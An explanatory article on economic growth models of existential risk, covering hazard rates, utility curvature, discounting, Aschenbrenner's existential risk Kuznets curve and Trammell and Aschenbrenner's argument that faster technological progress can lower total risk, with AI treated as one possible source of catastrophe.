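# Advanced AI as an existential risk in economic models of technological progress

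## How economists put the end of the world into a growth model

Growth economics studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries. A small part of the field now deals with the chance that the technology behind this rise could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. These economists model a society that chooses between more consumption and a better chance of survival. Artificial intelligence entered these models as one of several possible causes of catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), a draft circulated from Columbia University, Leopold Aschenbrenner began by observing that innovation can both cause and prevent catastrophes, "such as nuclear war, extreme climate change, or powerful artificial intelligence run amok".

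The phrase refers to a powerful system that acts against human interests. Aschenbrenner's introduction adds only that AI might bring great advances in the next century and that "some worry" about it. Later he mentions that more powerful AI may come with higher consumption and that a society can spend money on AI safety. His equations have a single risk that covers AI, warheads and carbon emissions together, and it rises with total consumption and falls with total safety spending. He does not discuss how a system would escape control, how fast the harm would come, or whether safety spending would work on AI as it works on the locks of nuclear weapons.

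The wording spread quickly. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in September 2019 under the title *Existential risk and growth*. The working paper that followed, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), kept "run amok", dropped "powerful" and added pandemics to the list. In a plain-language summary, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner wrote instead of AI that "could go rogue", a fear he attributed to people such as Elon Musk.

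Aschenbrenner's definition of catastrophe also limits which AI disasters the model can describe. He assumes that welfare drops to zero and stays there. This fits extinction exactly, and he thinks it fits a war that returns humanity to the Stone Age well enough. He explicitly excludes a slow, irreversible spread of global authoritarianism. An AI that took control but left people living tolerable lives would therefore fall outside the model, even if they never regained control.

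### Hazard and survival

To put a catastrophe into a growth model, an economist needs a measure of how dangerous each moment is. The usual one is the hazard rate, δ: the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Let M(t) be the probability that civilisation still exists at date t. It starts at 1 and shrinks continuously at the rate δ, much as a bank balance shrinks under a steady percentage charge. The result is

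M(t) = e^(−D), where D is the sum of all the hazard rates from now until t.

Carried on over all future time, D is the cumulative risk, and e^(−D) is the chance of surviving forever.

A common benchmark, which Aschenbrenner adopted for an illustration, is a hazard of 0.1% a year. Over 100 years the hazards add up to 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is a little under 10% because the catastrophe can happen only once. Over 1,000 years the chance of catastrophe is 63%, and over 10,000 years the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

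Humanity can have a chance of surviving forever if the hazard falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at the same 0.1% but declines by 1% a year. The hazards over all future years then add up to only 0.1, so the chance of surviving forever is 90.5%, the same as the chance of surviving one century at the constant rate. If the hazard instead falls to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, it approaches zero, but the sum still grows without limit. Humanity would then have about a 40% chance of lasting a million years and no chance of lasting forever.

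Aschenbrenner sets aside natural dangers, which he considers negligible beside man-made ones, and the physical limits on how long any civilisation can last. In his model, surviving forever therefore means only that humanity never destroys itself.

### Utility and its ceiling

Survival has to be weighed against consumption, and for that economists use a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into welfare. Aschenbrenner and Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, use the same one:

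u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ equals 1.

Here c is consumption per person, and γ, the curvature of utility, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. The constant ū sets the value of being alive.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1/c, and as consumption grows, 1/c approaches zero and utility approaches ū. Jones, an economist at Stanford, sets average consumption in the United States today at 1, and his calibration then makes ū equal to 7. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times. Unlimited consumption would bring it to 7, adding a sixth to the welfare of a year of life. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling. Utility goes from 6 to 6.7 to 8.3 at the same consumption levels and keeps rising, though slowly.

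Much therefore depends on γ. Aschenbrenner interprets research on asset prices and labour supply as evidence that it is above 1. But those studies cover people whose consumption varies within ordinary bounds, while the models apply the utility curve to fortunes many times larger than anyone has had.

The constant ū allows life to rank above death. Both authors set the utility of being dead at zero. Jones calls this a free normalisation, meaning any other number would do, since only the gap between life and death affects choices. With death at zero, people prefer life only if its utility is positive. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without ū every life, however rich, would rank below death.

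With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of average American consumption. Jones puts that average at about $40,000 a year, so the formula implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The curve is best understood as describing how people in rich countries trade money against risk at roughly their present incomes.

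### What a year of life is worth

The utility function also yields the number that does most of the work in this literature, the value of a year of life. It is the welfare of one year, converted into consumption and expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption per person:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the welfare that one more unit of consumption brings. Jones estimates it for the United States from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. He takes a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with some 40 years left, which comes to roughly $250,000 a year. Dividing by consumption of $40,000 gives about 6. Aschenbrenner's illustration used 4, from a life-year worth $80,000 and consumption of $20,000.

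The ratio rises as people get richer. An extra year is still a whole extra year, but the consumption a person would give up to get it matters less and less to them. How fast the ratio rises depends on γ. Jones's formula, with today's value set at 6, gives these values:

| Consumption per person | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Today's US average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
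| Twice today's | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

Aschenbrenner concludes from this pattern that a richer society will choose to spend more on safety, even if its people care no more about the distant future than people do now. Jones concludes that a society that is already rich has little reason to risk everything to become richer still, while poorer people, who have more to gain from extra consumption, would accept a larger gamble.

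The estimate comes from people facing small personal risks, such as a slightly more dangerous job, in a world that would carry on without them. To apply it to extinction, an economist has to assume that the loss from extinction is the sum of the losses from each individual death. This assumption leaves out whatever people would pay for the survival of their children, their culture or the species, and nobody has observed a society paying to avoid its own extinction.

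### Discounting

The remaining tool is the discount rate, ρ, which sets how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of 2% to 5% from financial data and the 1.5% that William Nordhaus used in his climate model. At 2%, a year of life a century from now counts for about 13.5% as much as one today.

In these models, a decision-maker weights each future year's utility by the chance that anyone is alive that year and by the discount factor, then maximises the sum. The decision-maker is usually a social planner, an imagined individual who chooses for everyone. Aschenbrenner instead uses a typical member of the public, who is impatient and does not count population growth. Counting it would have the same effect as lowering ρ.

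The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on ρ, the rate at which future welfare is discounted. If utility and the annual extinction hazard δ are constant, expected welfare equals one year's utility divided by ρ + δ. With ρ at 2% and no hazard, the whole future is worth 50 years of present welfare. A hazard of 0.1% a year cuts that to 47.6, so removing the hazard for good would raise welfare by 5%. With ρ at 0.1%, the future is worth 500 years with the hazard and 1,000 without it, so removing it doubles welfare. With ρ at zero, the gain has no limit. This is why philosophers who reject discounting the welfare of future people rank preventing extinction above almost everything else.

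How much discounting matters depends on the model. In Jones's simplest model, the discount rate ρ cancels out because the gain from faster growth and the loss from extinction both last forever, so a higher ρ shrinks them in the same proportion.

Economists in this field judge outcomes by two measures. One is discounted expected welfare, which the impatient public in Aschenbrenner's model maximises. The other is the chance of surviving forever, which matters most to people concerned with the far future. A policy can raise one measure while lowering the other.

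### Why extinction differs from pollution

Environmental economists had already asked whether growth eventually reduces the harm it causes. In *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), Nancy Stokey built a simple model in which pollution first rises with income per person and then falls, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. The explanation depends on the same γ. If it is above 1, people who are already well off gain little from more goods, so they accept stricter rules in exchange for a cleaner environment. Growth could continue in Stokey's model only if the return on capital stayed constant as the rules became ever stricter.

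Aschenbrenner applied this mechanism to existential risk and found that the hazard rate could follow the same hump, which he called the existential risk Kuznets curve. He also pointed out that pollution reduces welfare, whereas an existential catastrophe ends it. If pollution lowers welfare by a tenth for ten years, the loss is about one year's worth of welfare. A one-time 10% risk of extinction takes away, in expectation, a tenth of all future welfare, which is five years' worth if the discount rate ρ is 2% and a hundred years' worth if ρ is 0.1%. Unlike the loss from temporary pollution, the loss from extinction risk grows with the value of the future.

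After pollution peaks, a country can get its clean air back, but the chance of survival M(t) can only fall or stay level, even once the hazard rate is falling. Survival depends more on the total area under the hazard curve than on the height of its peak, so a low hump that lasts for centuries can be worse than a tall one that passes quickly.

The evidence differs as well. Economists can compare pollution across many countries at many levels of income, but for extinction risk they have only one human history, which contains no extinction. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that his curve might take hundreds or even thousands of years to unfold, so a few centuries of data around the present would probably show only rising risk.

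### Five positions on AI

Economists who use these tools disagree sharply about AI, and much of the disagreement is about what would happen without it. Aschenbrenner argued that growth makes a society safer, because one that stops growing stays exposed to the dangers it has already created, while a richer one will pay to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, added that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. In their 2025 revision of the paper, they criticise other economists for using models in which stagnation carries no risk.

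Jones (2023) treats advanced AI as a gamble between faster growth and a chance of extinction, and asks how long a society should keep taking it. He notes that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

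Other economists model an AI that takes control from humans. They compare a takeover by a system that serves human welfare with takeovers that cause extinction, immediately or later, and ask when it is better to delay building such a system or never build it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider harms that are hard to undo, whether or not they threaten human survival. They show that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology, because society can then learn how harmful it is before the damage becomes permanent.

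## The view that growth buys safety

Aschenbrenner's case for growth assumes an impatient public that starts paying for safety once it is rich enough. Whether it pays soon enough, and whether money can buy safety at all, depends on a few parameters that nobody has measured well.

### Two sectors and one hazard

The economy in the 2019 draft has a consumption sector and a safety sector. Safety goods are anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as pollution control, nuclear treaties and the containment of dangerous germs in laboratories. Each sector employs workers, who make its goods, and scientists, who find ideas that make those workers more productive. At every moment, society chooses how many people become scientists and how to split each group between the two sectors.

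Total consumption is C = A^α × (consumption workers) and total safety output is H = B^α × (safety workers), where A and B are the stocks of consumption ideas and safety ideas. New consumption ideas arrive at the rate S^λ × A^φ, where S is the number of scientists in that sector, and safety ideas follow the same rule. Because φ is below 1, percentage growth in ideas slows over time if the number of scientists stays constant. Steady growth in output per person therefore requires a growing population that supplies more and more scientists. The steady rate is the population growth rate multiplied by αλ/(1−φ), which measures the scale effect of research. If this fraction equals 2, 1% population growth sustains 2% growth in output per person.

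The hazard rate depends on the two outputs:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant. Raising total consumption by 1% raises the hazard by about ε%, and raising total safety output by 1% lowers it by about β%. Totals matter here, and averages per person do not, because the climate responds to all emissions together and a nuclear winter would depend on the whole stock of warheads. If both outputs double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, that is a rise of 7%. Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect of existential risk, and in a sense, he adds, it measures "the fragility of the world".

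The equations have no separate term for AI. New AI systems are among the ideas in A, and the services they provide are among the goods in C. Research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want) adds to B, and the work of running safeguards adds to H. A unit of AI services therefore creates exactly as much danger as a unit of anything else people consume. Extra spending on laboratory safety lowers the whole hazard, including any part that comes from AI. All scientists in the model are human, so new AI ideas can help them find further ideas, but AI can never do their work itself.

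Aschenbrenner also gives both sectors the same α, λ and φ, arguing that there is no reason to think safety research works differently, but some people think it does for AI. Under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which he announced the draft, a commenter cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that large numbers of people can work in parallel on an unsafe general AI more easily than on a safe one. If so, λ would be higher for consumption ideas than for safety ideas, and extra scientists would speed up dangerous work more than safety work. The reply in the thread granted that the model doesn't help with questions of that kind.

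### How much safety an impatient public buys

Aschenbrenner lets society choose the split of workers and scientists that gives a typical person the highest discounted expected welfare. For workers, the best split satisfies

safety workers / consumption workers = βδṽ / (1 − εδṽ).

Here ṽ is the value of a person's remaining future, measured in years of present consumption, so δṽ is the loss a person expects from the hazard each year. The numerator is the gain from a little more safety work, and the denominator is the gain from a little more consumption, set to 1, minus the harm from the danger that consumption adds.

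A rough calculation shows the mechanism. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, a year of life is worth 4 years' consumption and ρ, the discount rate, is 2%, so the whole future is worth about 4/0.02, or 200 years' consumption. A hazard of 0.1% a year then means an expected loss of a fifth of a year's consumption annually. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the formula implies that about 6% of workers should work in safety. If people grow richer while the hazard stays the same, a third of all workers should work in safety once a year of life is worth 20 years' consumption, and three-quarters should once it is worth 40. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 1.5, people reach those values when they are about 13 and 49 times as rich as today.

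A sensible society never lets the product δṽ rise above 1/ε, because beyond that point the danger added by extra consumption outweighs the enjoyment. As the value of life rises, the hazard therefore has to fall at the same rate. When γ is above 1 and people are already rich, each 1% of growth in consumption raises the value of life by (γ−1)%, so the hazard eventually falls at γ−1 times the growth rate of consumption. A steady percentage decline keeps the cumulative risk finite, which leaves humanity some chance of surviving forever. This holds for every positive discount rate, although a lower one brings more safety spending sooner.

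### Three degrees of fragility

If ε is below β, safety output has the stronger effect, and the hazard falls even if society always keeps the same share of its people in safety. Both sectors then grow at the same pace, and the hazard's annual growth rate is (ε−β) times that of total output. With ε at 0.3, β at 0.4 and total output growing by 2.8% a year, a hazard that starts at 0.1% falls by 0.28% of its current value each year, and the chance of surviving forever is about 70%. A society that adjusts its spending can only change the speed of the decline. In "Securing posterity", an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner imagines that in such a world "just a few people working on AI safety" might be enough.

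If the two values are swapped, so that ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the same fixed share leads to eventual catastrophe, because the hazard grows by 0.28% a year indefinitely, doubling about every 250 years. Society can avoid this only by continually moving people into safety work, which an impatient public wants to do if γ is above 1. In the long run, almost everyone then works on safety. With the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, consumption per person ends up growing by about 0.5% a year, although 1.8% is feasible, and the hazard falls by about 0.24% a year. Replying to a reader of the forum post, Aschenbrenner explained that consumption can grow even as its share of workers shrinks toward zero because the population keeps growing. The absolute number of consumption scientists therefore still rises, and their ideas more than offset the smaller share of workers.

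If γ is 1 or less, the value of life rises too slowly to bring this about, and catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. With γ equal to 1, it approaches zero, but so slowly that the yearly risks still add up without limit.

In the worst case, catastrophe is certain. This happens when ε/β is greater than 1 + αλ/(1−φ), where αλ/(1−φ) is the scale effect of research. Suppose that consumption per person stays constant and nearly everyone works on safety. Population growth at rate n still raises the hazard at the rate (ε−β)n, because more people consume more in total. Better safety ideas lower it at a rate of at most βn × αλ/(1−φ). When the first rate is greater than the second, the hazard grows whatever people do.

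| Ratio of ε to β | Fixed share of people in safety | Best path, γ of 1 or less | Best path, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Hazard fades, survival possible | Hazard fades, survival possible | Hazard fades, survival possible |
| Between 1 and 1 + αλ/(1−φ) | Hazard grows, catastrophe certain | Hazard falls too slowly or not at all, catastrophe certain | Hazard rises, then fades, survival possible |
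| Above 1 + αλ/(1−φ) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

Aschenbrenner considers two ways out of the worst case and rejects both. People could let their consumption shrink forever, but life would eventually become worse than death. They could also stop population growth, but he thinks this brings only temporary relief, since safety technology would stop improving and the hazard would stay constant. That reason does not follow from his equations. With a constant number of safety scientists, the stock of ideas would keep growing, though at a falling percentage rate. With the α of 1 and φ of 5/6 from his simulation, safety output would eventually grow like the sixth power of time. Suppose β is 0.3 and ε is 0.9, values that fail his test, and total consumption stays constant. The hazard would then fall like time to the power −1.8, fast enough to keep the cumulative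 risk finite. With a φ of 1/2, though, safety output would grow only like the square of time and the hazard would fall like time to the power −0.6, so catastrophe would still be certain. Stopping population growth can therefore save some of the worlds that fail his test, but not all.

### Which of these worlds is ours?

Aschenbrenner infers from the last century that ε is probably above β. World output has grown manyfold, and he thinks the risk has too, since nuclear winter, catastrophic climate change and engineered pandemics all became possible in that time. He found no good data on safety spending, but he notes that people made almost no effort against such dangers a century or two ago and make much more now. If the hazard rose even though a growing share of output went to safety, ε must exceed β in his formula.

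This evidence is weak. Nobody has observed the hazard rate, and a rise in risk since 1945 could come from a single invention, the atomic bomb, as easily as from growth in total consumption. The formula also makes the hazard infinite when safety output is zero, so it cannot describe a past in which people spent nothing on safety and faced very little man-made risk.

For the scale effect of research, he takes a range of 1/2 to 2 from earlier work by Charles Jones and Paul Romer on the economy as a whole. He suspects that the low end is more realistic, because newer studies find that research yields less and less per scientist in many industries. If the scale effect is 2, humanity can cope with an ε up to three times as large as β, but if it is 1/2, the limit falls to one and a half times β.

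He gives examples to show how little it takes to cross this line, and one is slightly off. He writes that with a scale effect of 2, an ε of 3/2 and a β of 1/2 would put the world in the hopeless category. But (3/2 − 1/2)/(1/2) is exactly 2, so this pair lies on the boundary, and only a larger ε or a smaller β would cross it. Catastrophe still comes eventually, because he finds that on the boundary consumption per person settles at a fixed level and the hazard stops falling. His examples for a scale effect of 1/2 are correct: an ε of 3/4 with any β below 1/2, or an ε of 1/2 with any β below 1/3.

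Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" but leaves it aside for the rest of the draft. He reasons that if catastrophe is certain, no policy can change the chance of surviving forever, so people who care about the far future should act as if they live in a world they can save. A commenter on the forum post objected that humanity might last tens of millions of years even if it is bound to end, and that lengthening such a future would still be very valuable. Aschenbrenner answered that worlds with lasting survival are far more valuable, but said he wanted to think more about the others, especially if growth might one day work completely differently.

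The abstract of the 2020 working paper omits the earlier draft's warning that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable. Aschenbrenner also changed the source of the dangers from "technological innovation" to "human activity". The new wording fits the equations better because the hazard in them depends on how much people consume and not directly on what they have invented. The main conclusions about the hump-shaped path of risk, faster growth and stagnation stayed the same.

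### A simulated history

Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case to see the path between now and the distant future. He set γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, ρ at 2% and population growth at 1% a year. A computer searched for values of the remaining parameters that would produce one year resembling the present, in which a year of life is worth 4 years' consumption, consumption per person grows by about 1%, about 95% of workers make consumption goods, and the hazard is about 0.1%. He then started from the far future and ran the equations backwards. He discarded the resulting histories that begin with very fast growth from almost nothing, because recorded history began with slow growth that later sped up. He offers the simulation as an illustration and does not claim to have calibrated it.

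In the simulated history, the hazard rises for centuries while nearly everyone works on consumption. As people get richer, workers move into safety first, and scientists follow much later. The hazard keeps rising for some time after this shift begins because the economy's growing scale still outweighs the extra safety. It then peaks and, in the long run, falls at a constant percentage rate. This process is slow compared with forecasts of dangerous AI within decades.

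Even on the best path that an impatient public would choose, the chance of surviving forever from now on is about 19.3%. Aschenbrenner warns that this figure depends on his choice of a 0.1% hazard today. If the whole hazard curve were half as high, the chance would be 44%, and if it were twice as high, less than 4%.

He calls this path a "democratic possibilities frontier", meaning the best that well-designed institutions can achieve for a public that discounts the future. On this view, the growing danger of the last hundred years may reflect people's impatience rather than a failure of markets or governments. But he acknowledges that protection from extinction is a global public good, which benefits every country regardless of who pays for it, so actual spending is probably below the optimum. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, raises the more fundamental objection that rival states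 and firms do not behave like a single planner.

### Faster growth, booms and standstill

Aschenbrenner then doubled population growth to 2% for 30 years around the present, which leaves the population permanently about a third larger than it would have been. He uses this to represent any lasting boost to the economy, such as easier trade, more research or more people in work. The hazard at first rises faster than it would have without the boost, and it stays higher for so long that an observer with centuries of data would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people also become rich sooner, so they shift resources to safety sooner, and the hazard starts to fall earlier. The chance of surviving forever rises from 19.3% to 20.8%, which is equivalent to removing about 75 years of exposure to today's hazard.

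A temporary boom has the opposite effect. When he set population growth at 2% for 40 years and then at zero for the next 40, the population returned to its old path. People ended up no richer, and so no more concerned about safety, but they had gone through a period of extra risk. The chance of survival fell by about 0.17 percentage points. A slump followed by a full recovery increased the chance.

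He fears stagnation most, because it would keep the hazard at its present level. In his simulation, a society that stagnates at a hazard of 0.1% a year has a 19.3% chance of lasting 1,645 years, and the growing society has the same chance of lasting forever. In the Works in Progress essay he compares humanity to a ship in a storm, which is safer hurrying to harbour than staying where it is.

The comparison between growth and stagnation depends on what stagnation halts. In Aschenbrenner's version, progress in safety stops along with progress in consumption. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that a society could stop expanding consumption and continue safety research, and that the hazard might then decay to zero. Under the simulation's own parameters, if consumption per person stayed at today's level while safety output per person grew by its long-run 1.8% a year, the hazard would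 fall by 0.44% a year and the chance of surviving forever would be about 80%, four times that of the growing society. So in this model, growth in consumption improves safety only indirectly, by making an impatient public more willing to pay for it. Anyone who could secure the safety spending by other means would want slower growth in consumption.

For AI, much also depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a transition risk. A state risk comes from having a technology and lasts as long as the world stays at that level of technology, while a transition risk comes from developing or introducing the technology and occurs only once. In the 2019 equations every risk is a state risk, because the hazard depends on the amount of consumption and not on the arrival of new technology.

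A commenter in the forum thread argued that stopping growth would make the world much safer. The commenter started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Excluding the dangers that require further progress, chiefly unaligned AI and threats nobody has yet foreseen, the commenter arrived at between 0.3% and 4%. The reply was that Ord's figure covers the whole century and mostly reflects inventions still to come. If today's hazard is 1% per century and comes mostly from existing weapons and an unstable climate, a halt would lower it only to something like 0.8%.

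Both can be right. A world that stopped developing technology at a risk of 0.8% per century would still eventually suffer an existential catastrophe, but it would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the risk that Ord assigns to the next hundred. When a danger does not yet exist, stopping is much less reckless than the analogy of the ship in the storm suggests.

Aschenbrenner accepted part of this in his Works in Progress essay, noting that one could model the risk as coming directly from technological development instead of from the activities it makes possible. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that technology is a more likely source of the danger than consumption, an argument Harris (2023) sets out in *Summary*. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in 2024, they tied the hazard to technology.

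### Wealth or patience

Making people richer and making them more patient are two ways to get them to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner compares the two with an approximation that holds when people are rich and the hazard is small, in which the demand for safety equals the value of a year of life divided by the discount rate ρ. Halving ρ doubles that demand, while doubling consumption multiplies it by 2^(γ−1).

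If ρ starts at 2%, doubling consumption has the same effect as lowering ρ to 1.87% when γ is 1.1, 1.41% when γ is 1.5, 1% when γ is 2, and 0.25% when γ is 4. The effect is larger for people who are not yet very rich. For example, if γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth 4, doubling consumption raises that value to about 6.5, which has the same effect as lowering ρ to roughly 1.2%.

In the Works in Progress essay he goes further and suggests that relieving poverty might do more to prevent a catastrophe than funding safety work or preaching concern for the far future. Supporting this claim would require comparing costs, which he does not do. The draft leaves the comparison between speeding up growth and paying for safety directly to future research.

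As historical evidence that wealth changes priorities, he compares two pandemics. In 1918, American restrictions on public life lasted about a month on average, although the influenza was arguably deadlier than Covid-19 and killed younger people. In 2020, when the country was much richer, it suspended a large part of its normal activity. The contrast fits the theory, but the two episodes also differ in medical knowledge, the reach of government and how many people could work from home, and each of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

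The essay ends by warning people who campaign about existential risk that greater fear of catastrophe may lead an impatient public to slow growth, because faster growth raises the danger for several hundred years before it lowers the total. Aschenbrenner sees signs of this in the United States, where he blames cautious drug regulators for delaying coronavirus tests, treatments and vaccines in 2020. He argues that people who slowed growth for this reason would make themselves safer but leave later generations at greater risk.

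## The argument that faster progress lowers total risk

Thorstad's objection to the 2019 equations is part of a wider argument. In *High risk, low reward* he examines the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. Harris summarizes this as a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% per century. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but does not accept it.

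The threat of bioterrorism grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, regardless of how much they consume. If technology drives a risk, a model that ties the risk to consumption gives little reason to expect it to fall. Thorstad also doubts that extra work on safety always helps. Technology that could deflect asteroids would probably also be used in mining and war, and so might increase the danger of an impact. Even if the model correctly describes what societies should do, they may not do it.

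Much depends on whether the risk eventually falls. A commenter under the summary gives an example based on Thorstad's paper. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century forever, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. An invention that permanently halved the risk would raise that multiple to nine.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their technology-based model of December 2024 withstands Thorstad's criticism. They also removed the two sectors, the scientists and the growing population. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* had suspected, without checking, that population growth mattered little to the old results. The commenter thought those results depended mostly on the assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk.

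### Less time at each level

The central result can be derived without economics. Let A be the level of technology, a single index that rises over time, and suppose that the hazard rate depends only on A. Each level brings its own dangers and protections. For instance, people may know how to engineer a pathogen, but also how to detect a new disease and make a vaccine. The hazard rate may therefore rise or fall as A increases.

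Because technology passes through each level once, one can add up cumulative risk, D, level by level instead of year by year, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time spent there:

D = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA,

where s(A) is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A. A higher speed makes the fraction smaller.

Suppose one stage of technological development carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years. It adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, so the chance of surviving it is 90.5%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and adds 0.05, and the chance of surviving it rises to 95.1%. If the next stage is more dangerous, faster progress brings it sooner, and people alive at the time see the hazard rise more quickly, but the world would have had to go through that stage anyway.

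Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in this model acceleration either lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged. If the total hazard over all technology levels is finite, moving faster through any part of the path reduces it. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration does not change that, but a permanent one may make survival possible. For example, if the hazard is inversely proportional to the technology level and technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like 1/t and its sum over time is infinite. If technology instead grows like the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t² and the sum is finite.

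A permanent standstill ends in catastrophe, as in the 2019 model. A setback is no better in the paper's example, where a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and heavily polluting industrialisation again. If such setbacks kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

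The argument shows only that faster progress cannot reduce the chance of lasting survival if hazard depends on technology alone. It gives no reason to think that advanced technology will be safer. It also assumes that everything affecting the hazard advances together. The authors acknowledge that speeding up vaccine development while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

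### Giving up consumption for safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add policy. Technology now sets the most that people could consume, A, and policy sets the share x that they are allowed to consume, so actual consumption is C = A × x. Society gives up the rest, either by banning risky production methods or by paying for safeguards such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

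δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

Here α and β have different meanings from those in the 2019 model. If technology rises by 1% and the share x stays the same, the hazard rises by about α%. If society cuts x by 1%, the hazard falls by about β%. The model assumes that α is positive, so progress without a change in policy always makes the world more dangerous. This is the pessimists' view of history, and the question is whether policy can reverse the trend.

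Faster progress can lower total risk only if β is greater than α. Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard formula into δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β, where A is technology and C is consumption. If society freezes consumption and puts all later gains into safety, each doubling of technology halves the hazard when α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard stays constant if α and β are equal, and rises if α is larger. When β does not exceed α, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent catastrophe, and the paper treats that as the destruction of civilisation by other means. Changing the speed of progress would not help in that case.

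The authors assume that β is greater than α, but they have no measurement to support this. For AI this is a strong assumption, because it implies that a society willing to give up enough of the benefits can always reduce the danger faster than new capabilities add to it.

A social planner who discounts the future at the rate ρ then chooses x at every moment. The hazard follows the same hump as before. At first the planner allows everything, and the hazard rises at α times the growth rate of technology. Once people are rich enough for some sacrifice to be worthwhile, x falls, and if γ is above 1, the hazard falls too.

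The critical value is 1 because, once mitigation has begun, the planner must equate the welfare gain from 1% more consumption with the expected loss from the extra hazard it would cause. The gain is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the loss is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future.

- If γ is above 1, the welfare from 1% more consumption shrinks as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard must therefore shrink by a steady percentage each year, which keeps cumulative risk finite.
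- If γ is exactly 1, the welfare from 1% more consumption stays constant and the value of the future grows along a straight line. The hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow.
- If γ is below 1, the welfare from 1% more consumption and the value of the future grow at the same rate. The hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain.

The 2019 model had the same threshold, so Thorstad's point about technology does not by itself refute the Kuznets curve. His doubts about whether safety efforts work and whether governments act optimally still apply.

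The authors accept that faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year, ρ is 2%, α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, which gives civilisation an expected remaining life of 200 years. A society that stopped advancing at a hazard of 0.1% a year could expect 1,000 years, though it would not last forever either.

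In *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?* (1995), Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon found conditions under which the growth path with the highest expected discounted welfare also has the lowest probability of catastrophe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the two aims never coincide exactly, because an impatient planner always accepts more danger than someone who cares only about survival. They argue that technological progress can still improve the chance of survival under such a planner.

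### A simulation from 1949

The paper illustrates the model with ρ at 2%, γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2 and technology growing by 2% a year. The first year can be read as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. The remaining values were chosen, partly to make the graph clear, so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around year 100.

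On these numbers the hazard peaks at about 0.18% a year around 2049. In the long run it falls by 0.4% of its value each year, while consumption grows by only 0.8% a year although technology would allow 2%. The planner's restrictions become so strict that within 60 years of the peak, people give up more than half of what they could consume.

The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. In Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation, which had the same hazard today, it was 19.3%. The difference comes from the choice of model and parameters, not new evidence about the world. The 65% corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43, of which only about 0.035 comes before the peak. Most of the risk comes during the long decline afterward, because a hazard that falls by 0.4% a year takes more than a century to halve. The hazard drops below 1% per century between 600 and 700 years after the peak,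 well within the 50 centuries in the time of perils hypothesis.

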